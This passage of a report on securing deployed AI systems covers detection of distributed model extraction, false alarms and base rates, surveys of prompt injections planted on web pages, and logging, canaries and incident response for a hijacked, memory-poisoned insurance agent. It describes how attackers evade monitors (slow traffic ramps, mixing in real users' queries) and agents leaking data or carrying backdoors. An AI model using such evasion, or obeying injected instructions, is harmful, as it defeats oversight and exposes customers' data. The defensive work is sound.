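| Detector | Harmless traffic flagged | Attacks caught at 5% of traffic | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' test | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
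| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detectors, which Liu and colleagues had to adapt from other settings. The harmless traffic was also unusually easy to model because the researchers drew it at random from the same collections as the reference traffic, whereas customers' interests on a real service change from week to week.

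In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), the independent researcher Khilar tried the same test on a log of real chatbot conversations. The thresholds were meant to flag 1% of weeks without an attack, but the test flagged 11.6% of them. Khilar then added simulated campaigns to the log, each using 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 per account. Monitors that examined accounts individually caught essentially none of the campaigns.

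Khilar's own detectors look for a group of accounts whose topics have moved together away from the previous month's traffic. They compare this group with the most coordinated groups in earlier weeks, because ordinary users also act alike when students share a deadline or a company runs the same script from several accounts. On 17 weeks of data not used to design them, the detectors caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When the attacker mixed in ordinary prompts, only one detector still worked, catching 50–96%.

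No detector can distinguish a campaign from honest customers who behave exactly like it. Khilar shows that if such customers appear in a share π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a share α, the chance of catching the campaign in a given week is at most α/π. If these lookalikes appear in 10% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1%, that chance is at most 10%. In the experiments, groups that ran a standard mathematics test from a few accounts were real lookalikes, setting off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as extraction did.

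The less a campaign differs from ordinary use, the longer it takes to detect. At a false-alarm rate of α, the best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D measures how much a week with the campaign differs from one without it. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is roughly nine weeks. An attacker who halves D doubles the wait and may finish before the test detects the campaign. An attacker can also evade detection by increasing the traffic slowly, so that the detectors' baseline for normal use comes to include the campaign.

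These results are probably too optimistic for a large service. The attacker's accounts made up 14–50% of those in each test, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Hiding does make the attack less effective. In a small test, campaigns that evaded every detector improved the copied model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. The work is a preprint by one person, but Khilar recorded 184 predictions in advance and published the 74 that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely.

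### What Anthropic detected

Companies that run large services have evidence beyond the text of the queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports three campaigns to extract the abilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

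Anthropic found some of the evidence in the queries, which included tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, concentrated on a few abilities valuable for training, such as coding and tool use. But it attributed the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, in some cases with help from other companies. The accounts it links to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent traffic at the same times. Khilar's experiments suggest that the two kinds of evidence work well together. When the detector was given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could find 96–100% of them, although this test assumed that the operator knew how many accounts to look for.

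Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, while it was still active and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges took place before it noticed, so we don't know how long the campaign ran undetected.

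The report shows that an operator can find some very large campaigns. Anthropic gives no false positive rate, and it doesn't estimate how many campaigns it misses, so readers can't tell what share it finds. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses its findings to argue for export controls, so independent confirmation of the attributions would be valuable.

Attackers can also hide their queries among other people's. Anthropic describes one reseller of access that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests. According to Khilar, Anthropic has since reported campaigns that relayed real users' requests. If the attacker just saves the answers to real users' questions, the queries may contain no sign of extraction.

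An operator that misses the queries used to distil its model may still be able to recognise the copy. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) looks for evidence of distillation in the suspected copy's behaviour, and describes itself as a first step. This kind of test doesn't depend on how many accounts the attacker used, but someone has to suspect a particular model and be able to query it, so the operator couldn't test a copy that a company keeps for internal use.

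## False alarms, rare attacks and how detectors are tested

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and attackers hijack 100 of them. Its detector catches 95% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 95/10,094, or about 0.9%.

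If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is almost 1, so precision depends mainly on the false alarm rate, *f*. Raising the detection rate, *d*, from 95% to 100% would increase the company's precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and 95 true ones, raising precision to about 49%.

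*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about ordinary networks. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a rate that low and still catch at least half of the intrusions. His numbers were assumptions, but he expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks.

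He also predicted that too many false alarms would teach security staff to ignore real ones. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts how, in 2013, a newly installed tool at the American retailer Target detected malware meant to steal customers' card details. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

### Adding a second check

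The company could run a second detector on the sessions the first one flags. Suppose the second also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of harmless sessions, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would keep about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, raising precision to about 47%. The company would miss about ten attacks a day instead of five. Because the second detector checks only 10,094 sessions instead of a million, it can be much slower and more expensive per session than the first.

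The errors may not be independent, though. If both detectors read the same text, a security newsletter that quotes a prompt injection could trigger false alarms in both. If the second detector wrongly confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain and precision would be only 1.8%. An attacker who knows about both detectors can also look for wording that gets past both. A better second check would use different evidence, such as whether the agent tried to open a record unrelated to its task.

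Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an analyst's verdict shouldn't be treated as certain.

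Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting may work for model extraction, which takes many queries, but a hijacked agent can email a confidential file in seconds.

### How often attacks happen and succeed

The 100 hijacked sessions in the example are invented. No operator appears to have published the share of its agents' sessions that attackers hijack. The best public evidence on frequency comes from searches for injected instructions on web pages.

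Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed that 12,075 were instructions meant for an AI system. These appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording.

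About 81% of the confirmed instructions came from the websites' own operators. The most common type told the model to return random numbers. Others were meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content or improve somebody's reputation. In the full dataset, which also drew on two other sources, about 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and headers, so an agent that receives only the visible text would not read them.

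Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether 13 models would follow such instructions when summarising a page. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

These results can't be converted into a base rate, because agents don't choose pages at random and Common Crawl doesn't contain private emails or the claim forms that the insurer receives. If agents did read ten random pages in each of a million sessions, they would come across about 80 pages with planted instructions and, at 8% compliance, obey about six. Some of those six might only have produced random numbers. An attacker who targets the insurer directly could cause many more hijackings than that.

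Google published a similar study of Common Crawl in April 2026. It also began with a search for familiar phrases, but most matches were harmless, often research papers or blog posts about prompt injection. Google then had its Gemini model classify the intent of each suspicious text, and people reviewed the results. The remaining instructions included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files.

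Google found 32% more malicious instructions in the archive from February 2026 than in the one from November 2025. It gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The attacks were mostly simple, and Google thought a command to delete a user's files was unlikely to succeed. The archive leaves out most social media.

Planted instructions, attempted attacks and successful attacks need separate counts. A planted instruction is text on a web page, and it may be a joke or a website owner's request. It leads to an attempted attack only if its author meant harm and an AI system reads it, and the attempt may still fail. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, but Google had counted planted instructions and didn't report any hijacked agents.

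Attempted attacks also far outnumber successful ones in ordinary computer security. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied 115.6 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and only about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The 0.01% is the alerts' precision as evidence of a successful attack, not a base rate, because it excludes events that raised no alert.

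The centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in those four years, and one of them set off more than 1,000 alerts. The network alerts could not have detected four of the 11, so missed attacks were a problem as well as false alarms. Part of the centre's network is deliberately open to outside researchers, which makes malicious connections harder to recognise than on a typical company's network.

### What "99% false positives" meant

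Alahmadi and colleagues at Oxford studied what security analysts thought of their alarms. They surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, five of them in the UK. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers recruited participants through senior contacts, so the sample wasn't random, but heard no new themes after the 19th interview.

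In the survey, 14 of the 20 participants agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One participant said 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was an actual threat, and another said 50 in 200.

The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless events that the tools flagged. In the example of the million sessions, about 99% of the alarms are also false, even though the detector flags only 1% of harmless sessions.

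Many of these alarms were "benign triggers", which analysts distinguished from false alarms. In a benign trigger, a rule correctly detects what it should, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has chosen to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. In Yang and colleagues' data, 49% of the alerts at the supercomputing centre were benign triggers.

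Other alarms came from badly written rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, because the customer still needed protection from real attacks.

Operators of AI systems can expect similar problems. A company's own security tests may contain genuine prompt injections, and a detector that flags them is working correctly. The operator can prevent these alerts by exempting the accounts that run the tests, whereas a detector that mistakes harmless activity for an attack needs a better rule. But an attacker could use any exemption to avoid detection, so the operator should make each one as narrow as possible.

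Commercial pressure can increase the number of alarms. Five of the seven centres monitored other companies' networks, and some staff said that analysts passed on doubtful alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent. The same detector can therefore look less accurate at one organisation than at another.

### From the laboratory to live systems

Laboratory tests often contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Attacks make up 40% of the 5,000 prompts in the collection that HiddenLayer recommends, for example. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts would raise 1,900 true alarms and 30 false ones on this collection, for a precision of 98%. In the company's million daily sessions, the same detector would have a precision of 0.9%.

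*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gives several other reasons why machine learning that detects intrusions well in tests can fail in operation. It is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at telling new attacks from other unusual activity. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic is also so varied that much of it looks unusual.

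The paper also describes a "semantic gap" between an unusual result and what it means, so operators struggle to tell compromise from drift. Stanford University lecture slides that draw on the paper recommend narrowing a detector's scope and finding out what it can and can't detect. For the insurer, a detector that looks only for agents opening unrelated policies would be easier to test than one that looks for any unusual behaviour.

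Moving a detector to another organisation can cause further errors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks or explains security alerts. It reports that models trained in one security operations centre "consistently fail to generalize to others". For example, a model may learn to treat the computer that runs a company's own security scans as always harmless, but a computer with the same features elsewhere could belong to an attacker. Organisations also record their alerts in different formats.

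This explanation is plausible, but the survey has little direct evidence for it. Only one of the 87 studies tested a method in more than one environment, and that study shares authors with the survey. Of the others, 79 used a single environment and seven were conceptual or based only on simulation. It would be more accurate to say that the methods are rarely tested in other environments than that they "consistently fail" there.

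Only nine of the 87 studies used real alerts from a security operations centre or tested software in use. In one of them, a filter caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts with a false positive rate of 0.001%, the rate Axelsson doubted anyone could reach. But the filter examined alerts that other tools had already raised, which is easier than searching all of a network's activity, and the result comes from a single organisation.

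### Requirements for a sound test

A test should include the harmless traffic that a detector will face in use, such as security newsletters, staff tests and strange but honest requests, and enough of it to measure a low false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless sessions, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. No false alarms in 1,000 sessions is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms a day for the company. Establishing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 sessions without a false alarm.

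The test should use adaptive attackers, since the study of twelve defences found that success against fixed attacks predicts little. It should also include types of attack that the detector's designers didn't use. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

Randomly splitting a collection of attacks doesn't ensure that the test attacks are new to the detector. In Khodayari and colleagues' full dataset, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. A random split would put the same templates in both the training and test sets, so a detector could score well by memorising them. Researchers should instead reserve whole templates, and preferably whole types of attack, for testing. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend training on earlier data, testing on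 later data and reporting how performance declines over time.

The test should measure how long detection takes and what the attacker does in the meantime. The supercomputing centre detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but in one case the attacker was downloading files to a server two minutes after getting in. For an agent, counting the tool calls before the alarm may be more useful than counting the minutes.

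Finally, researchers should compare detectors at the same alarm budget, the number of alarms that staff can investigate in a day. Suppose the company's analysts can investigate 160. The original detector catches 95 attacks but raises 10,094 alarms, so if the analysts choose 160 at random, they will find one or two attacks. A detector that catches only 60% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.01%, raises 60 true alarms and 100 false ones. The analysts can investigate all 160 and find 60 attacks. The first detector might do better if it ranked its alarms by confidence, so the test should allow ranking.

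### Datasets for testing detectors

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 22 datasets, mostly of ordinary network activity or security alerts. The table compares two resources from their survey with the collection of 5,000 prompts and the instructions found on web pages.

| Collection | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE, from Microsoft | 1.6 million real alerts, with analysts' verdicts | Time taken to reach each verdict, and the context of each organisation |
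| Agent Security Bench | Prompt injection, backdoors and memory poisoning against agents | Real alerts and a measure of how quickly analysts investigate them |
| Collection of 5,000 prompts | Both attacks and harmless prompts | A realistic share of attacks, and the actions an agent takes after reading them |
| Khodayari and colleagues' web injections | More than 15,000 instructions from real websites | Sessions in which agents read them, and attacks with unfamiliar wording |

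None of the four meets all the requirements. GUIDE comes closest to an analyst's real workload, but the survey describes it as a general collection of security incidents, not of attacks on AI systems. Agent Security Bench contains more relevant attacks but would not show how many alarms a detector would raise in a normal week. Combining them wouldn't solve the problem, because GUIDE's alerts don't record what an agent was reading or doing.

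A fixed dataset cannot include an adaptive attacker, because an adaptive attacker responds to the detector being tested. Researchers could publish a dataset of harmless sessions and known attacks, then give a separate team limited time and computing power to design new attacks for each detector. They would need to report both limits so that others could compare the results.

The Oxford programme's planned database could help if it includes harmless alarms as well as attacks. Louise Axon, who co-wrote the 2022 study of analysts, now works on the programme (University of Oxford, *Louise Axon-Jones*). Her study suggests recording why an analyst dismissed each alarm, because alarms triggered by harmless activity need a different remedy from those caused by a detector's mistake.

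## What continuous monitoring requires at each stage

Suppose the insurer builds its own claims assistant. It downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old claims. It then connects the model to internal documents and lets it send email and query the policy database. The assistant handles a million sessions a day.

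The insurer has to start keeping records before the assistant has any users, because investigators may later need to know what the model learned from and who approved it. The table sets out one workable plan, with illustrative intervals and division of work. Much of the plan follows *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) and *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of several allied countries.

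| Stage | Records to keep | Check | How often | Who is responsible | What an alarm triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Source, date and hash of each file, and who approved it | Verify signatures, look for hidden instructions and odd duplicates | Every batch | Data team | Set the batch aside and find any training run that used it |
| Training | Hashes of the base model, data and training script, plus settings and checkpoints | Compare the script with the approved copy, test the new model for hidden behaviour | Every training run | Machine-learning team | Stop the run and keep its files for investigators |
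| Storage | Who reads, copies or changes the weights, and how much data leaves the servers | Compare hashes, look for unexpected readers and large transfers | Hashes daily, access continuously | Infrastructure team | Block the account and isolate the server |
| Release | Signed list of weights, software, system prompt and tool permissions, with test results | Verify the list, stage attacks and confirm that the logs show them | Every release | Release manager and a second approver from security | Stop the release |
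| Operation | Each session from input to action, and the release that handled it | Attest the servers, compare tool calls with the task, run input detectors | Tool calls before they run, attestation hourly and at every restart | Security operations centre | Hold the action, suspend the agent's credentials and investigate |
| Update | What changed, who changed it and why | Repeat the release tests, compare old and new answers to saved inputs | Every change to the model, prompt, tools or software | Release manager | Return to the previous release |
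| Retirement | List of remaining copies, accounts, keys and logs | Confirm that old keys fail and old servers don't answer | At shutdown and a month later | System owner | Revoke access again and find out who is still using the system |

Because the work is spread over so many teams, an alarm at one stage may not reach the people who need to act at another. If the data team finds a poisoned batch in June, a model trained on it in January may still be serving customers, and someone needs the authority to switch it off. The NSA recommends that whoever is accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity also be accountable for the security of its AI systems.

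### Tracing a model back to its data

The insurer can't inspect its base model's training data. NSA advises customers to ask the developer to certify that the data contained no known compromised material, and to be cautious about using a model without that assurance. That certification covers only poisoning the developer has found. The insurer can also test the base model for backdoors, but the tests can miss them.

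Its own fine-tuning data carries a different risk. Old claims contain text that claimants wrote, so an attacker may be able to plant training examples by filing claims. A signature added when a claim enters the dataset can prove that nobody has changed the claim since, but it can't prove that the claimant was honest.

The NSA recommends recording every change to the data in a ledger that people can add to but not edit, with each person signing their own revisions. An engineer who crops a photograph, for example, adds the cropped version as a new entry. Suppose investigators discover that fraudsters filed 300 claims with an insurer, all containing the same odd phrase. The ledger lets them find the dataset versions that include those claims, the training runs that used those versions and the releases that resulted, so they don't have to suspect every model the insurer has trained since the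 first of those claims arrived.

Investigators also need to know which sessions a poisoned release handled, so each session record should include the release number or the hash of the weights.

### Deciding what counts as an update

NSA's 2024 guidance calls for a full evaluation before an organisation deploys a new version of a model. The 2025 guidance calls for verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model. The insurer may change its model's weights once a month, but its employees add documents all day, and the assistant may save notes in any session. If a full evaluation takes four hours, the insurer can't run one after every new document.

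The insurer could reasonably limit the full evaluation to changes in the weights, system prompt, tools or software. For a new document, the insurer can check that the author has permission to add it, scan the text, and rerun a fixed set of questions every night. A malicious document could still do damage for up to a day, or longer if none of the questions causes the system to retrieve it.

A legitimate update can also hide an attack. The update changes many answers at once, so detectors that use the old model as their baseline raise alarms, which staff may dismiss. The insurer can reduce this risk by running the previous release alongside the new one on 1% of sessions for a week, without acting on the old release's answers. Staff can then investigate disagreements that the update doesn't explain.

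Monitoring teams should compare the results by type of claim and customer as well as overall. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on AI that handles personal data, cites a medical study in which COVID-19 caused a major shift in the data that a dedicated drift detector caught but overall accuracy did not reveal.

### Decoys in the database

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies suggest placing "canaries" where an agent would find them only if it had exceeded its intended limits.

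The insurer could add 50 decoy policies, or canaries, for people who don't exist. No honest claim requires opening one, so an agent that does is almost certainly doing something wrong, unless staff are running a test or a bulk report. If the database holds a million policies, an attacker who reads 100,000 at random has over a 99% chance of opening at least one decoy. An attacker who reads 1,000 has only about a 5% chance, and one who wants a particular customer's policy will probably never open a decoy. Canaries are therefore useful for detecting bulk theft, but not for detecting the hidden order to email one policy.

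### Retiring the system

When the insurer replaces the assistant, it has to find every account and key that the old one used. Robert Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that responds to customers' security incidents, recommends listing these before anything goes wrong. His list includes API keys, service accounts and the tokens that let one program act for another. Without a complete list, the insurer can't confirm that it has revoked them all.

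The insurer should also erase the drives before reusing them, as NSA advises. But someone may discover a compromise only after the system has been retired, and investigators would then need the old weights. NSA recommends archiving an encrypted copy and a hash of every release in tamper-proof storage and keeping the encryption keys elsewhere. The insurer could keep that archive for as long as it keeps the logs, then destroy the keys.

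### Renting the model instead

If the insurer rents a model through an API, it can't see the model's weights or internal activity, and the provider can't see what happens after the model returns its output.

| Evidence | Provider | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and serving software | Can check them directly | Can only compare samples of answers |
| Internal activity | Can measure it | Can't see it |
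| Prompts and answers | Can see them, unless the contract prevents it from keeping them | Can log them |
| Origin of a retrieved document | Usually unknown | Can look it up |
| Tool calls | Can see the model ask for one | Can see whether it ran and what it returned |
| Consequences, such as a wrong payment | Unknown unless the insurer reports them | Can see them, sometimes weeks later |
| Similar attacks on other customers | Can look for them | Unknown unless the provider reports them |

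Suppose the assistant emails 40 policies to strangers between 10:00 and 10:20. The insurer finds no hidden instructions in the documents and suspects a software fault. The provider discovers that one of its servers was running altered weights until 10:20, but does not know about the misdirected emails. If both companies log the same request number for each answer, they can check within minutes whether that server produced all 40 emails.

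The provider would need to tell the insurer which version of the model produced each answer, and when it plans to change versions. After a compromise, it should disclose the affected times and request numbers, and any suspicious use of the insurer's keys. The insurer would need to tell the provider the request numbers of suspicious sessions, which keys may have leaked, and what harm followed, and send any injected text it has found. It can usually leave out its customers' names.

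Companies often don't exchange this information. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three NIST workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants were unsure what companies should report to their suppliers and customers, or when, and complained that nobody has much incentive to report incidents. According to research in the review, privacy promises to business customers may also prevent a provider from sharing activity logs.

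The insurer therefore has to negotiate these duties before signing the contract. NSA's 2024 guidance will be of little help if the insurer rents a complete assistant, because it doesn't apply to organisations using AI systems that others have deployed.

### Storage

If each session's record takes up 50 kilobytes, a million sessions a day produce 50 gigabytes, or about 18 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing a full year of records would cost about $365 a month. Indexing the records to make them searchable would cost more, at $100 a day or $36,500 a year, assuming a price of $2 per gigabyte. An insurer of this size could afford both storage and indexing.

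The insurer couldn't practically save all of the model's internal activity. The NSA recommends logging "intermediate states" as well as inputs and outputs, but does not say which ones. If the model has 32 layers and each produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, that is about 262 kilobytes per token. A session of 5,000 tokens would produce 1.3 gigabytes, and a million sessions a day would produce 1.3 petabytes (1.3 million gigabytes), roughly 26,000 times as much as the ordinary records. The insurer would do better to run a probe during the session and save only the probe's score.

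Rao and colleagues also identify fragmented logs as a barrier. A single claim may pass through a web server, the model's server, the document index, the database and the mail server, each with its own log. The insurer needs to give each session a number that all five systems record, and to synchronise the systems' clocks. If the clocks are two seconds apart, an email may appear to have been sent before the assistant read the document that caused it.

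### Privacy

Claims contain addresses, bank details and descriptions of injuries, so a full log would be a valuable target for attackers. Removing names from the log isn't enough to protect people's privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's actions could help someone identify its user.

Deleting the log quickly protects customers but destroys evidence. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days for espionage intrusions, so at least half last longer than a log kept for 90 days. The insurer could keep the full text for 90 days and a 2-kilobyte summary of each session for two years. The full text would need 4.5 terabytes and the summaries about 1.5, together about a third of the storage needed to keep the full text for a year.

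The summary could include the tool calls, the release number and a hash of each passage the assistant retrieved. If investigators find a malicious claim form a year later, they can hash its passages and search for the sessions that read them, even though the text of those sessions is gone. The insurer should use a hash that requires a secret key. Otherwise anyone who steals the summaries could hash every possible policy number and look for matches.

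Customers in the EU can sometimes require a company to erase their data, which is a problem if nobody can edit the log. The insurer can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key, then destroy that key when the data must be erased. This makes the text unreadable and leaves the log unchanged.

### Protecting the logs

An intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence of the attack. NSA recommends backup storage that prevents anyone from changing the log data. The insurer can also link its records so that changes show. For each new record *r*ₙ, it computes

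*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where *c*ₙ₋₁ is the result for the previous record, and H and ‖ mean the same as in attestation. Changing one old record changes every later result.

An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate all of the log's hashes, so the server should send its latest hash to a separate system every minute. The intruder can then rewrite only the last minute of entries without causing a mismatch.

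The calculation can't detect actions missing from the log, so the insurer also has to compare independent records. If the mail server sent 41,310 emails for the assistant today and the assistant's log lists 41,302, someone needs to explain the other eight. A sudden drop in log entries should also raise an alarm. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices include a shutdown policy for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them.

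The logs can also carry an attack, because they contain the text of any prompt injection. A language model that summarises alarms for analysts will read that text, so the model should have no tools and should not be able to close a case by itself.

### Delay and staffing

Running a 0.3-second check before every tool call adds three seconds to a session with ten calls. The insurer could run it only before actions it can't undo, such as sending an email. Holding each outgoing email for five minutes would give slower detectors time to finish, and few claimants would notice.

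In most cases, software has to make the first decision and suspend the session, and an analyst can later decide whether to resume it. Some of the more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that automated attacks and agent failures may happen faster than staff can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, automatic suspension would interrupt about 100 legitimate sessions a day.

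The analysts will probably cost more than the storage. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, the 160 alarms a day in the earlier example would take about 373 hours a week. The insurer would need 11 analysts, each spending 35 hours a week on this work. The less precise detector, with 10,094 alarms a day, would require about 670.

Finding these analysts may be difficult. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe had trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. One also said that organisations were unclear about what to do after detecting an anomaly.

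### Responding to a hijacked agent

Suppose the mail check holds an email because it contains an unrelated customer's policy. An analyst finds hidden instructions in a claim form, and a note in the assistant's memory that a certain repair shop never needs an inspection. The insurer could respond in this order:

1. Suspend the agent's email and database access. Disconnect the affected server from the network but leave it switched on, because turning it off erases its working memory.
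2. Copy the server's memory, the weights, the system prompt, the saved notes, the document index and the logs. Hash the copies so that investigators can later prove nobody changed them.
3. Revoke every credential the agent could read, including ones it apparently never used. Then test the old credentials, since some tokens keep working until they expire.
4. Compare each part of the system with the signed list and restore any part that differs. If the weights match, leave them alone.
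5. Remove the malicious form from the document index and the false note from memory.
6. Find the sessions that read either of them, and correct what the assistant did in those sessions.
7. Check that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting the agent, as the October practices recommend.

The first two steps can conflict. Copying everything may take an hour, during which a connected agent could send more policies to strangers. Suspending its tools first may alert the attacker, but it is the safer choice when the agent is leaking customers' data. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that sets out what the company can isolate without stopping its business, and the consequences of doing nothing. The insurer might decide in advance that the assistant can keep answering employees' questions while its email access is turned off.

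*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* suggests switching to a safe backup model. This would help if someone had altered the weights, but in the claim form case the backup would read the same documents and false note.

Clearing the memory takes more than deleting the original note. If the assistant used that note in 340 later sessions and saved 25 new notes during them, some of the 25 may repeat the false claim in other words. If the memory log records which notes each session read and wrote, the insurer can find and review all 25. Otherwise, the insurer may have to restore the memory from before the form arrived and lose every legitimate note saved since then.

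The insurer also has to deal with what the assistant did. If 60 of the 340 sessions ended with an approved claim, staff need to review those 60 again. They can reverse some payments but can't recall emails that have already been sent. They also need to keep these sessions out of the next fine-tuning dataset, because the NSA warns that inaccurate material can compromise a model trained on it and any later model built on that one.

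### Recovering a model from computer memory

The copy of the server's memory matters because the running model may differ from the file on disk. An intruder could change the weights after the server has loaded and checked them. The malicious extension that Rahaman and colleagues built works this way, inside a running model.

David Oygenblik, a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech, helped develop two tools for recovering models from memory. Both start from a snapshot of the main processor's and graphics processor's memory, find the data that describes how the model's layers connect, and use it to locate the weights. The first, AiP, recovered the weights and structure. The second, ZEN, also recovered the code that performs each layer's calculations, which matters because an attacker can put a backdoor in the code instead of the weights. Investigators can then insert the recovered parts into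 a similar known model and run it in isolation.

*Enabling Live Behavioral Monitoring of Mission-Critical AI Systems* (Oygenblik) reports results for six customised models with 4.7 million to 6.7 billion weights. Each recovered model scored exactly as well as the deployed one; an object detector, for example, scored 91.1% both times. An investigator could compare the recovered weights with the approved ones and test the copy for backdoors without touching the live service.

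These results cover only six models and come from a developer of the tools. Oygenblik expects difficulty with specialised models that don't resemble any known base model. A snapshot also captures only one moment, so it won't reveal changes to the weights that an intruder has already reversed.

Oygenblik proposes to extend this work to live monitoring with a system called AEGIS, which would learn the normal range of activity in each layer and the usual paths through the code, then report departures from them. The work is planned for June 2026 to May 2027, and there are no detection results yet. To avoid slowing the model down, AEGIS would start detailed logging only after an anomaly such as a wrong classification. That could be a problem for the insurer, which may not learn that a claim decision was wrong until weeks later.

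### When retraining is necessary

Recovering from most compromises doesn't require retraining. The insurer can replace stolen keys, delete malicious documents and notes, and restore altered weights from the archive. Retraining won't recover a stolen copy of the weights.

The insurer has to retrain the model if every available version was trained on poisoned data. If the poisoned data was in the insurer's own claims, the insurer can remove the poisoned claims and fine-tune the original base model again. Training the poisoned model further on clean claims would be quicker but might leave the backdoor in place. If the base model already had the backdoor, the insurer needs a different base model.

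If investigators find only 200 of the 300 poisoned claims and retrain without them, the new model could learn the same backdoor from the other 100. Dropping everything from the suspect accounts or months is safer, and the insurer can accept losing some good data because fine-tuning costs far less than training a base model.

### What the law requires

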